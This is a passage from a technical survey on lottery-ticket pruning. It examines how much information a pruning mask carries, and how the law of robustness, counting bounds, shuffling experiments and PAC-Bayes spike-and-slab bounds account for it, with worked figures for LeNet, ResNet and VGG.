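p_eff = I(m; D) + k·log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε).

W is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, and J is an upper bound on how fast the output changes with the weights. Both terms of p_eff are in bits, although nats would be enough for the proof and would make the theorem slightly stronger.

Bubeck and Sellke gave a sparse version of their bound that holds for any mask, however it is chosen. It replaces p with k·log(p·(1 + 60WJ/ε)), which covers the case where the mask holds as much information about the data as it can. Kumar and colleagues extend this to masks that hold less information. If the mask is chosen independently of the data, only the kept weights count towards the bound.

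The inference about pruning also assumes that training puts a lot of information into the mask. IMP trains the network on the whole data set many times before fixing the mask, while pruning at initialisation uses the data briefly or not at all. If the assumption holds, two networks with the same density could have different effective parameter counts, and only the one pruned by IMP might have enough effective parameters to fit noise smoothly.

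In the coin-toss example, suppose each kept weight takes 5 bits. With a mask fixed in advance, the network must keep at least 144,000 weights to reach 720,000 bits. If a mask of 3.6% density holds its full capacity of another 6.2 bits per kept weight, the minimum drops to about 64,000.

A recent analysis supports part of the premise for SNIP. In *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026) study networks with one hidden layer and compute the scores from a single example. The SNIP score of a weight is then the product of a factor for its input, a factor for its hidden unit, and the size of its random initial value. GraSP, which scores weights by their effect on the gradients that drive training, has almost the same form. With 784 inputs and 300 hidden units, the scores depend on the data through only 1,084 numbers. If the initial weights are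 known, varying these numbers can move the scores of the 235,200 weights above or below a threshold in at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, each giving a mask, whereas there are about 2⁵²⁶⁰⁰ possible masks of 3.6% density. In this simplified setting, a SNIP mask can therefore hold at most a fifth of the information about the data that an arbitrary mask of that density could. SynFlow scores weights without using any data, so its masks hold no information about the data.

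### Memorising noise

Since I(m; D) is out of reach for realistic networks, Kumar and colleagues measured substitutes for it. The first was how much of a noisy training set a pruned network could fit. They compared IMP, magnitude pruning after training, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow on three data sets:

- 30 Gaussian points in 30 dimensions with random ±1 labels, learned by a network with two hidden layers. They averaged over 250 networks, each with its own data, and counted a point as memorised only if the network was highly confident of its label.
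- FashionMNIST images with Gaussian noise of variance 3 added and the true labels kept, using two hidden layers of 200 units and ten random seeds.
- A noisy version of CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with four layers.

On all three, IMP networks fitted more of the training set than networks of the same density pruned by the other methods. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to information in the mask.

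The Gaussian experiment is the cleanest, because random labels leave nothing to learn except the noise. The FashionMNIST labels are correct, so a network can fit them partly by recognising the clothes through the noise. In every case, IMP masks may do better simply because they are easier to train, whatever the labels. One could test this by finding a mask with IMP on one set of random labels and training the masked network on another. If the advantage came from information about the first set, it should disappear. Kumar and colleagues don't report such a test, and they don't measure the Lipschitz constant of any network, although the theorem is about smoothness.

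### Correlation with the noise

Kumar and colleagues' second substitute was the correlation between a network's outputs and the label noise, which is the quantity used in the proof. They labelled 1,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension 50 with a teacher network and added noise of variance 1 to the labels. They then ran IMP on a five-layer student network, removing 20% of the weights every 100 passes through the data, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

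The correlation rose while the student trained, fell at each pruning step, and rose again. After about nine rounds, with roughly 13% of the weights left, it began to break down. In separate runs without pruning, a higher learning rate made the correlation grow faster, and adding enough noise to the gradients made it vanish. Kumar and colleagues conclude that gradients carry information about the data into the network, and that IMP can trade parameters for information repeatedly.

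A high correlation implies that the network as a whole holds information about the data, but that information need not be in the mask. A network with a random mask also fits noise when its weights are trained, even though its I(m; D) is zero. The experiment would look much the same if the weights held nearly all the information.

### A network with 21 weights

Only one experiment, by Kumar and colleagues, estimated the information in the mask itself. The network had three inputs, four hidden units and 21 parameters, and each data set had six examples with inputs of ±1 and random labels. They estimated the information as the entropy of the mask over 32,000 sampled data sets, and using 1,000 gave the same curves. Masks from IMP and magnitude pruning after training contained more information than masks from SNIP and GraSP.

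They predicted this ranking, but they doubt that the experiment is representative. At high sparsity, every method caused layer collapse, in which pruning removes all the weights of one layer and the network stops responding to its input. The experiment is also tiny. Ignoring the order of the examples, there are only 54,264 possible data sets, so a mask can hold at most 15.7 bits of information about the data.

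Another difficulty is that the estimate measures the information that the mask gives someone who knows the initial weights. The theorem, like the bounds for whole fixed-mask classes, also holds on average with the information that the mask gives someone who doesn't know them, which may be less. A ticket counts as a large model only if this second amount is high. The permuted masks of Adnan and colleagues suggest that some of the information does not depend on the particular starting values, but the number of bits is unknown.

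### Does the dense network have to be trained?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that tickets cannot be found without training the full network. Their theory gives a weaker conclusion, that the mask must depend on the data. They acknowledge that methods which learn a mask directly, such as edge-popup, raise I(m; D) too. Arora and Teuscher compared several approaches on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 at a density of 1.44%:

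| Method | How it chooses the mask | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMP with rewinding | Repeated training of the network | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | Search on the data, weights frozen early in training | 80.3% |
| Gem-Miner | Search on the data, weights untrained | 77.9% |
| SynFlow | Scores computed without data | 70.2% |
| SNIP | Scores computed from data before training | 67.7% |
| GraSP | Scores computed from data before training | 62.6% |
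| Edge-popup | Search on the data, weights untrained | 10.0% |

Concrete Ticket Search, the paper's own method, trains the dense network for only 7.5 passes through the data, then freezes the weights and looks for a mask that reproduces the dense network's outputs. At a density of about 0.7%, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for IMP, so finding a good ticket doesn't require training the dense network to the end.

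The two searches that come close to IMP both use the data heavily, which fits the information argument. But edge-popup also searches using the data, and it does no better than guessing at this density. SNIP and GraSP do worse than SynFlow, although they use the data and SynFlow doesn't. So putting more information about the data into the mask doesn't necessarily improve the network. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, noting that copying the training data into the mask would raise p_eff without improving the network.

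### How much the theorem can explain

The theorem's condition is necessary for smooth fitting but not sufficient, so even n·d ordinary parameters may not be enough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites results for models that train only the output weights over random hidden units. In the settings studied, these models stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

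The theorem's lower bound is also numerically very weak. For data of MNIST's size (n = 60,000, d = 784), with δ = 0.05, c = 1 and the largest possible margin, ε = 1, it requires a network with p_eff = 10,000 to have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.013. Typical Gaussian inputs on this scale are about 1.4 apart, so any function that outputs −1 at one and +1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. The theorem shows how the quantities scale but doesn't establish whether a particular ticket is smooth.

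Nor can the mask change p_eff by much at realistic widths. For the Lenet ticket with 5-bit weights, maximum information raises the count from 47,900 to 107,400, which lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1.5. With real-valued weights the effect is smaller still. Bubeck and Sellke's general estimate of J for a network with three layers is of order p³ if inputs and weights have size at most 1, so each kept weight counts for about 60 bits. The mask adds at most 6.2 bits per kept weight, or 10%. (Better estimates of J exist for networks whose layers have limited norms, and the mask then matters more.)

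Even 107,400 is far below the roughly 900,000 that the law suggests for MNIST at the lowest effective dimension. If the law is taken at face value, this ticket could not fit noise smoothly with either an IMP mask or a random one. Yet IMP tickets are more accurate than random subnetworks at high sparsity, so something other than smooth fitting of noise probably explains their advantage here.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the theorem mostly does not cover large language models, which are trained on each example only once and so do not fit the data below the noise level. They expect similar results to hold for these models, but proving this would take a different approach.

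### Later versions of the law

Work since 2022 has mostly tested the assumptions of the dense law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the isoperimetry condition on the inputs. According to Peter, the resulting bound for classes with p parameters loses the factor d, so the argument for n·d parameters depends on isoperimetry or something like it. Peter's theorem allows inputs with heavier tails and keeps the original rate as long as the complexity of the class, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. When d is well above 61, a smooth fit at the original rate would exceed that limit, beyond which the guaranteed minimum for a smooth fit drops to order n·√d. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, again with a requirement of order n·d.

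The follow-up with the clearest consequence for masks is about networks with one hidden layer. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, bounds the smoothness of a ReLU network by the number of kinks in the function it computes, meaning the distinct hyperplanes where its slope changes. With at most n kinks, a network that fits ε below the noise level satisfies

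Lip(f) ≥ constant · ε · √( n / ((kinks + 1)·log(…)) ),

where the logarithm contains the number of kinks, n, d and 1/ε. The width of the original network does not appear. A pruned network has at most one kink per surviving hidden unit, so it needs about n surviving units, up to the logarithm, to fit noise smoothly. No amount of information in the mask can replace them.

This agrees with the memorising network of Kumar and colleagues, which keeps one unit per training example. That network is also smooth, which shows that their theorem is nearly tight, although its frozen incoming weights would account for n·d parameters even if the mask were ignored.

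### Capacity helps the fit and loosens the bound

A high effective parameter count is an advantage under the law of robustness, but the same information in the mask makes the generalisation bound worse in Theorems C.1 and C.2. These results are consistent because the law applies only to networks that have already fitted noise. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random and a network makes no training errors, its predictions will still disagree with the labels of at least 10% of new examples with the same label noise. Any valid bound on its generalisation gap must therefore be at least 10 percentage points.

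The memorisation experiments can also be read as comparing the size of one fixed-mask class with that of the union over all masks. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses training accuracy on random labels as a close proxy for Rademacher complexity, which appears in generalisation bounds. With ±1 outputs, a best accuracy of 75% corresponds to a complexity of 0.5, and 100% to a complexity of 1. Training with a mask chosen in advance tests one fixed-mask class, while IMP on the random labels searches the union. The extra labels that IMP memorises are a rough measure of how much larger the union is, and a bound that covers every mask has to account for that difference.

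Smoothness can tighten the bound. Under isoperimetry, a network with Lipschitz constant L chosen from a class of N can correlate with the noise by at most about L·√(2·ln N / (nd)). In the coin-toss example with L = 1 and ln N = 50,000 nats, this limit is 0.32, while the limit without smoothness is above 1 and therefore vacuous. Bubeck and Sellke accordingly describe their law as an improved generalisation bound for smooth functions. Applying it to a ticket requires an upper limit on the ticket's Lipschitz constant, which neither the ticket's density nor the information in its mask provides.

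## How much of a mask's detail does a ticket need?

The 59,500 bits for the LeNet mask specify the exact position of every kept weight. If many other masks of the same density would work equally well, most of that description is unnecessary. One way to test this is to scramble a mask and retrain the network.

### Shuffling a mask within its layers

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) randomly permuted masks within each layer, which preserved the layer's density but changed which connections were kept. They tested masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, and masks that keep the largest untrained weights. Accuracy after training stayed the same or improved for all four methods. Drawing new initial weights under the original masks did not reduce accuracy either. With GraSP, keeping the weights it ranked as least important gave the same accuracy.

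The improvements occurred with SynFlow at high sparsity. SynFlow scores a weight by the paths that run through it, so once a unit has lost some outgoing weights, its incoming weights score lower and are often pruned next. This removed 31% of the units in ResNet-20 and 69% in ResNet-18, at the densities in the third column of the table below. Shuffling reduced these figures to 1% and 3.5%.

Magnitude pruning after training, by contrast, loses accuracy when its masks are shuffled, so the choice of individual weights matters as well as the layer densities. It also keeps full accuracy at lower densities than the methods that prune before training. The table gives the lowest density at which each method matches the full network's accuracy (TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet).

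| Network | Task | Magnitude pruning after training | SNIP | SynFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 26.2% | only where random pruning also does | only where random pruning also does |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.9% | 41% | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 3.5% | 10.7% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 32.8% | only where random pruning also does | only where random pruning also does |

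When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP and SynFlow later in training, the pruned networks became more accurate and also more sensitive to shuffling. The insensitivity therefore comes from using these methods on untrained weights.

Arora and Teuscher blame the scores, which rate each weight as if it were the only one removed, although the effect of removing a weight depends on which others remain. In VGG-16 at high sparsity, SNIP and GraSP masks usually did worse than IMP masks even on the quantities SNIP and GraSP are meant to optimise. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation based on the weights that remain. They found that shuffling barely changes the distribution of weight values in each layer, whereas random pruning of the whole network changes it about three to six times as much.

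### What a layer density costs

If only the layer densities matter, the mask has a short description. LeNet has three weight matrices, with 235,200, 30,000 and 1,000 weights. Stating how many weights to keep in each takes 18 + 15 + 10 = 43 bits, or 30 nats. A random number generator can then choose the positions, using a seed fixed before the data are seen. With 5-bit weights, the bound on the gap falls from 0.79 to 0.53, the same to two decimal places as for a mask fixed in advance.

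The saving is larger in bigger networks. ResNet-50 has 54 layers, and recording the number of weights kept in each takes at most about 21 bits, so fewer than 1,200 bits are enough to give every layer's density. Listing the positions of the kept weights in a mask of 32.8% density would take about 23 million bits. SynFlow and magnitude pruning before training don't use the data, so for them even the densities add nothing to the bound.

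The short description applies only to the shuffled mask, so one has to train with that mask to benefit. The saving is also limited to the less accurate tickets. Among the methods that Arora and Teuscher compared on a ResNet-20 at 1.44% density, those that lose accuracy when their masks are shuffled reached at least 77.9% accuracy, and the others reached at most 70.2%. Their own search found masks that are sensitive to shuffling even on untrained weights, so a mask chosen at initialisation can contain useful detail.

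### How much detail IMP masks need

Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, permuted the IMP masks of VGG-19 tickets on CIFAR-10 and drew new initial weights. Permuting within layers lowered accuracy somewhat, and permuting across the whole network, which also destroys the layer densities, lowered it far more. The first layer of VGG-19 has only 1,792 parameters, so removing 99% of them would leave 18. IMP avoids this by pruning that layer lightly.

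Kuhn and colleagues repeated the test down to a density of 1.2%. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, tickets shuffled within layers performed almost as well as the originals. In a small vision transformer, only the original mask with its original weights worked well. These tickets started from their initial weights, without rewinding. Frankle and colleagues note that shuffling doesn't hurt such tickets in larger networks, so the result for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 may not hold for rewound tickets.

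Part of an IMP mask can be predicted without the data. Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Pruning at Initialization*, found that IMP tends to keep weights that were already large at initialisation. Because the initial weights are random and independent of the data, a code for masks can use them. If every kept weight in the LeNet ticket came from the larger half of the initial weights, describing the mask would take 49,700 bits instead of 59,500, and the bound would fall from 0.79 to 0.75. So this tendency helps only a little unless it is very strong.

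### Masks that come from elsewhere

A mask can have any amount of detail without loosening the bound, as long as the detail doesn't come from the training set. Several experiments use masks like this, or seem to.

*Masks computed from noise.* *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) used images with random pixels and random labels to compute pruning masks at initialisation, and these masks worked as well as those computed from real data. Bar and Giryes report that SNIP, GraSP and IMP lose only a little accuracy when they choose masks using random inputs. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 2% density, SNIP masks computed from Gaussian noise gave 77.2% accuracy, about the same as SynFlow. The one complete failure was a VGG-19 at 2% density on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 1%, no better than guessing among the 100 classes.

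These masks contain no information about the training set, so I(m; D) is zero. Bar and Giryes also use a linear model to explain why such masks can work. If the mask keeps up to s weights, chosen at random with larger weights more likely, and suitably rescales them, the expected squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most ‖w‖²/s, where w holds the initial weights. After training, the error also depends on how far the weights have moved, so the argument suits very wide networks, whose weights move little.

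Morcos and colleagues found tickets on one image collection and trained them on another, using six collections in all. Tickets from the large collections ImageNet and Places365 came close to the performance of tickets found on the target data, but often fell slightly short. The mask was chosen using the source data, and the kept weights had already trained on that data for one to three passes. The mask therefore adds nothing to a bound on the target data, as long as the two data sets are independent.

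They also split CIFAR-10 into two halves and found that VGG-19 tickets found on one half worked well on the other. This suggests that the useful part of a mask is not specific to the training examples. The result doesn't show that I(m; D) is small, because the two halves may produce very different masks that work equally well.

One could also split MNIST for the LeNet ticket, choosing the mask on 30,000 images and computing the bound on the other 30,000. The weights could still train on all 60,000, because the bound holds for every setting of them. Halving n raises the bound, but leaving out the mask's 59,500 bits lowers it by more, so it falls from 0.79 to 0.74. If 6,000 images were enough to find the mask, the bound would be 0.55.

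Kuhn and colleagues found tickets in ordinary networks, used the kept weights as the initial means of the weight distributions in Bayesian networks, and trained again. For ResNet and VGG, the accuracy was comparable to that of tickets found by pruning a Bayesian network directly, but the vision transformer was less accurate than its ordinary ticket. Finding the mask in an ordinary network saves computation, since Bayesian training took three to seven times as long. It doesn't improve the bound, because both networks were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images and the mask contains as much information about them as before.

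Adewuyi and colleagues tried 20 random masks on two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, each allowing fine-tuning to change only 1% of the weights, and count all 20 as successes. For any two masks, about 0.5% of the weights selected by either were selected by both, as expected by chance. With five random masks at each density, performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning when as few as 0.05% of the weights could change, but collapsed at around 0.01%.

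These masks contain no information about the fine-tuning data. Most of what the network has learned is in the pretrained weights. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that each update matters only in a few directions, about 44 for one model and task, and that almost any large enough set of weights can reproduce the update in those directions. They cite earlier vision work in which random masks failed and careful pruning was necessary.

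A bound on the fine-tuned model must count the bits needed to describe the changes to the trained weights, but not those needed to describe the pretrained weights, provided that pretraining did not include the fine-tuning examples. In the smaller model, 0.05% of the weights is about 247,000. Even if each change took only one bit to describe, the counting bound would fall below 1 only with more than 85,000 training examples.

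### Paying for a set of masks

When many masks work equally well, a bound only has to account for narrowing the choice to that set, not for which of them was chosen. Suppose a fraction q of all masks are good enough, and we fix a long list of random masks before seeing the data. The first good one appears after about 1/q entries on average, so stating its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, however many weights the mask covers. If one LeNet mask in a billion were good enough, this would take about 30 bits.

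We can therefore read the shuffling experiments as rough estimates of q. For SNIP, nearly every mask with the right layer densities works, so q is close to 1 among those masks and only the densities take bits to specify. For fine-tuning, 20 successes in 20 trials imply with 95% confidence that at least 86% of random masks work, so choosing a good one takes at most about 0.2 bits.

For magnitude pruning after training, q is unknown. Frankle and colleagues repeated each CIFAR-10 experiment five times. Even if all five shuffled masks do worse than the original, up to 45% of the masks with those densities could still be as good, at the same level of confidence. The failures show that some masks do worse, but describing one that is as good as the original could take anywhere from about one bit to the full count.

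If q is tiny, searching the list is impractical, since a q of one in a billion would require about a billion training runs. The short description also applies only to the mask on the list, and IMP will almost certainly return a different one. A guarantee for the listed mask carries over to IMP's mask only if the two networks make nearly the same predictions on new inputs, which equal training accuracy doesn't establish.

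### What interchangeable tickets have in common

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied what a ticket preserves in networks small enough to interpret. Most of their example networks have 16 or 32 hidden units and learn a logical formula made of clauses. A clause is true if its four inputs are all 1, and the formula is true if any clause is. After a change of coordinates that undoes the network's first layer, each hidden unit has four numbers per clause. A unit with four positive numbers can detect the clause, while a unit with one positive and three negative numbers provides evidence against it. Bebchuk and Shavit call these sign patterns codes.

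In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, the full network reached 97.8% accuracy. They kept the 25% of weights that had ended up largest and reset them to their initial values. Accuracy was already 85.6% before any retraining and rose to 96.3% afterwards. But the retrained network had not rebuilt the same codes in the same places. One clause's code, for example, had moved from a crowded hidden unit to one that detected fewer clauses. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible codes but does not determine which unit will hold each code.

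That run kept the mask fixed and changed only the codes, so we can't tell from it how many masks are equivalent. In a more relevant experiment, they built masks from initial weights whose codes were already close to useful ones, and these masks often gave better accuracy than those from established methods. Quite different selection rules can therefore produce tickets for the same task.

Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas. In LeNet, counting masks that differ only in the numbering of hidden units as the same mask saves at most 2,600 bits, so the bound would improve much only if masks were interchangeable in many other ways.

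### Wide networks and narrow teachers

For whole networks, there is a proof that interchangeability can make up for size. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, study a procedure called guess and check. It draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until a network makes no training errors. They assume that some smaller network, the teacher, labels every possible input correctly. Let q be the probability that a random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Then the network that guess and check returns has a true risk below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

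n ≥ ( ln(1/q) + 3·ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

The proof treats the random networks as a list drawn before the data:

1. A network equivalent to the teacher probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries.
2. That network fits every training set, so the search stops there or earlier.
3. The search has therefore chosen from a finite class of roughly 1/q networks, and the union bound for predictors without training errors applies.

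Buzaglo and colleagues use programs written as bit strings to show why q can be large. Suppose all strings have 100 bits, but the computer ignores everything after an end marker. A program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, corresponds to 2⁸⁰ strings. A random string runs this program with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, so the program's complexity in the bound is 20 bits, rather than the 100 bits it would be if the bound counted individual strings.

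Surplus units play the part of the ignored bits. Let each weight take one of V values, including zero, with equal probability. Layer l of the random network has sₗ units, and layer l of the teacher has only tₗ. To copy the teacher, tₗ units in each layer take over its weights, and the weights that lead into them from surplus units are zero. All weights leading into the surplus units are free. Counting only the weights that have to take a particular value gives

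ln(1/q) ≤ ln V · Σ tₗ·(sₗ₋₁ + 1),

where the sum runs over the layers and s₀ is the number of inputs. If each unit also has a scaling factor, a single zero can switch the unit off, and the bound becomes ln V · Σ (tₗ·tₗ₋₁ + 2·sₗ).

A LeNet with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, a single output and 5-bit weights takes 1.33 million bits to describe weight by weight. If the teacher has hidden layers of 30 and 10 units instead, the first formula gives 133,000 bits and the second 123,000, close to the 119,000 it takes to describe the teacher alone.

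This is still far too much for 60,000 images. The first formula would require about 1.85 million examples to guarantee 5% error at 95% confidence. Even with a teacher that has one unit in each hidden layer, the guaranteed error would be 6.9%. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing 25% error for a ResNet-50 with 2-bit weights on ImageNet would require a teacher with a twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. No network has yet reached zero test error even on MNIST, and if the teacher makes errors, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

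The first inequality also applies to supermasks if one draws masks at random over fixed weights. LeNet has 2²⁶⁶²⁰⁰ possible masks, and at least one in about 2⁴³⁰⁰ would have to reproduce the true labels exactly for the inequality to guarantee 5% error from 60,000 images.

A sparse ticket differs from a narrow teacher in that its kept weights may be spread over all the units. Copying such a ticket requires nearly every other weight to be zero. Under a uniform draw, each of those zeros takes as many bits as any other value, so the total for LeNet is again about 1.33 million bits, compared with 107,400 for an explicit description of the mask and values. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the comparison can go the other way for a narrow teacher. The guarantee for picking the sparsest network that fits the data has an extra logarithmic factor for the positions of the weights, which random drawing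 avoids if the large network is not too wide.

The theorem is about typical networks among those that fit the data. Guess and check is feasible only for a few dozen training examples, and in earlier experiments at that scale it generalised as well as ordinary training. For larger n, the fraction of fitting networks with a true risk of at least ε is probably no more than about 2·exp(−(ε·n − ln(1/q))/6). A method that doesn't draw evenly from the fitting networks could still pick one from that small fraction. IMP is such a method, since it favours weights that started out large.

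## How do PAC-Bayes bounds charge for a mask?

The guarantee for guess and check depends on how likely a random draw is to produce a good network. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to any training procedure. They replace the logarithm of a count with the KL divergence between the distribution of networks that training produces and a distribution fixed in advance.

### A theorem about randomised networks

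The distribution fixed in advance is the prior, P. The distribution that training produces is the posterior, Q. It may depend on the training set in any way and, despite its name, need not come from Bayes' rule. The theorem covers a randomised predictor, which draws a fresh network from Q for every new input and returns that network's answer. Let R(Q) and r(Q) be the average true risk and the average training risk of networks drawn from Q. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) give the following form of a theorem by David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

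R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

with the KL divergence in nats.

If Q always returns the same network f, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), as *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) points out. The result is the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n), which is only 6.2 nats for n = 60,000. A sharper version of the theorem replaces the difference between the two risks with a KL divergence between two biased coins:

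kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). For a network without training errors, the left side is −ln(1 − R(Q)). Applied to the LeNet ticket with 5-bit weights, this version again certifies an error of at most 71%.

Randomising becomes necessary when the weights are real numbers. A Gaussian prior gives every individual network a probability of zero, so a posterior with a single network would have infinite divergence. Adding a little noise to each weight makes the divergence finite. Suppose the prior for a weight has mean u and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has mean w and standard deviation s. The divergence is then

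ln(σ/s) + (s² + (w − u)²)/(2σ²) − 1/2.

If σ = 0.1, s = 0.05 and training has moved the weight by 0.1, this comes to 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. A weight that tolerates more noise adds fewer nats, as long as s stays below σ, because the posterior specifies its value less precisely.

### A distribution over sparse networks

A Gaussian weight is almost never exactly zero, so a Gaussian posterior cannot describe a pruned network. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (Hayou, He and Dziugaite, 2021) and *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2022) therefore use a spike-and-slab distribution. Each weight is independently set to zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise drawn from a Gaussian (the slab). Let ρ be the probability of keeping a weight under the prior, and q the probability under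 the posterior.

Because the weights are independent, their divergences add up, and we can look at one weight at a time. The weight is zero with probability 1 − q under the posterior and 1 − ρ under the prior, which contributes (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − ρ)). When the weight is not zero, the ratio of the two densities is q/ρ times the ratio of the two Gaussians. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio contributes q·ln(q/ρ) plus q times the Gaussian divergence. The total for one weight is

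kl(q‖ρ) + q·[ ln(σ/s) + (s² + (w − u)²)/(2σ²) − 1/2 ].

The term kl(q‖ρ) is the mask part and the rest is the weight part. (In their main text, Hayou and colleagues print the posterior variance s² under the squared distance where the prior variance σ² belongs. Their appendix has the correct formula.)

For a definite mask, q is 1 for every kept weight and 0 for every removed one. A kept weight then costs ln(1/ρ) nats and a removed weight costs ln(1/(1 − ρ)). If the prior's ρ equals the actual density k/p, the mask part is

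k·ln(1/ρ) + (p − k)·ln(1/(1 − ρ)) = p·h(ρ)·ln 2,

where ln 2 converts the entropy h(ρ) from bits to nats. This is the counting cost again, 59,500 bits or 41,200 nats for the LeNet ticket.

Sakamoto and Sato explain that we cannot avoid this penalty by defining the prior only on the kept weights, because the prior would then depend on a mask found from the training data. The prior may use the target density, which can be fixed beforehand.

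PAC-Bayes can reduce the weight values' contribution to the divergence. If each of LeNet's 9,583 kept weights contributed 0.82 nats, as in the example, their total would be about 7,800 nats, compared with 33,200 for 5-bit values. The mask would account for 84% of the total divergence, and including it would raise the bound's complexity term from 0.26 to 0.64.

A posterior that makes some pruning decisions at random has a smaller mask part. With ρ = 3.6%, keeping one weight and removing another adds 3.36 nats. Tossing a fair coin for each adds 1.97 nats for the pair, exactly two bits less. In general, the mask part is the average description length of the masks drawn from Q minus their entropy, so the bound improves when many masks work equally well.

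Hayou and colleagues looked for this kind of freedom by training one network 30 times from the same initial weights, changing only the order of the examples. Magnitude pruning kept some weights in some runs but not in others, and the researchers suggest that a random mask might be better than any single mask. In their experiments, however, the lowest bounds came from keep-probabilities close to 0 or 1. Deciding independently whether to keep each weight ignores how weights depend on each other, so a random mask can combine weights that do not work together.

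### Why the prior is centred on the initial weights

The mean of the prior's slab must not depend on the data. Either zero or the weight's random initial value would work. Sakamoto and Sato chose the initial values because their experiments suggest that IMP finds winning tickets only close to those values.

Centring the prior on the initial weights works only together with the spike at zero. Under a purely Gaussian prior with that centre, the divergence would include the distance each pruned weight moved from its initial value to zero, so sparser networks would get worse bounds.

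IMP without rewinding fails in deep networks unless the learning rate is small. Sakamoto and Sato could not find winning tickets with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1. They then added the penalty λ·‖m ⊙ (θ − θ₀)‖² to the training loss to keep the surviving weights near their initial values θ₀, and IMP succeeded with λ around 0.0002. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights did not help. At a learning rate of 0.01, where IMP normally works, a strong penalty on size made it fail.

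The small learning rates that IMP needs make tickets more vulnerable to label noise. Sakamoto and Sato flipped some of the training labels at random and trained subnetworks of ResNet-20 at 10% density and VGG-16 at 1% density. The subnetworks lost accuracy above a certain learning rate when the labels were clean, but when many labels were wrong, accuracy generally kept rising with the learning rate.

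Sakamoto and Sato suspected that sharpness was the reason. The posterior adds noise to every kept weight, so r(Q) exceeds the training risk of the noiseless network by an amount that depends on how steeply the loss rises around it. In a flat minimum, the weights can take more noise and add less to the bound. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the weights. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate.

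| Network and density | Hessian trace, ordinary | Hessian trace, SAM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 10% | 1,556 | 365 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-20, 5% | 1,786 | 791 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16, 10% | 107 | 67 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| VGG-16, 5% | 171 | 79 | 91.8% | 93.1% |

So tickets do not have to lie in sharp minima, and VGG-16 benefits from flatter ones. For ResNet-20, the link between flatness and accuracy is weak. On CIFAR-100 at 5% density, SAM reduced its trace from 6,340 to 758, while accuracy stayed at 45.2%. Flatness also does not explain why large learning rates fail, because they already lead to flat minima and adding SAM to them did not produce winning tickets. That leaves distance from the initial weights as the better explanation.

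### What the bound tracks

Sakamoto and Sato then computed both terms of the bound, the training risk r(Q) and the divergence, for many ResNet-20 subnetworks at 10% density, produced by IMP with different learning rates. For each subnetwork, they chose the amount of noise that minimised the bound. As the learning rate rose from very low values, the divergence grew and the training risk fell, until the subnetworks were winning tickets. At rates too high for IMP, the subnetworks had worse values in the bound, in line with their lower test accuracy.

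A Gaussian prior centred on zero was misleading. When IMP fails, many surviving weights end up near zero instead of near their initial values. Their divergence from this prior is small, so the bound would wrongly predict good accuracy.

These results concern only the weight part. All the subnetworks have the same density, so the mask part is the same for each and cannot explain any difference in accuracy. The mask part is also large. For a network with 274,000 weights at 10% density, it is about 128,500 bits, or 89,100 nats, which alone would add 0.94 to the bound with 50,000 training images. The formula can therefore rank tickets correctly even though its bound on each ticket's error is almost vacuous.

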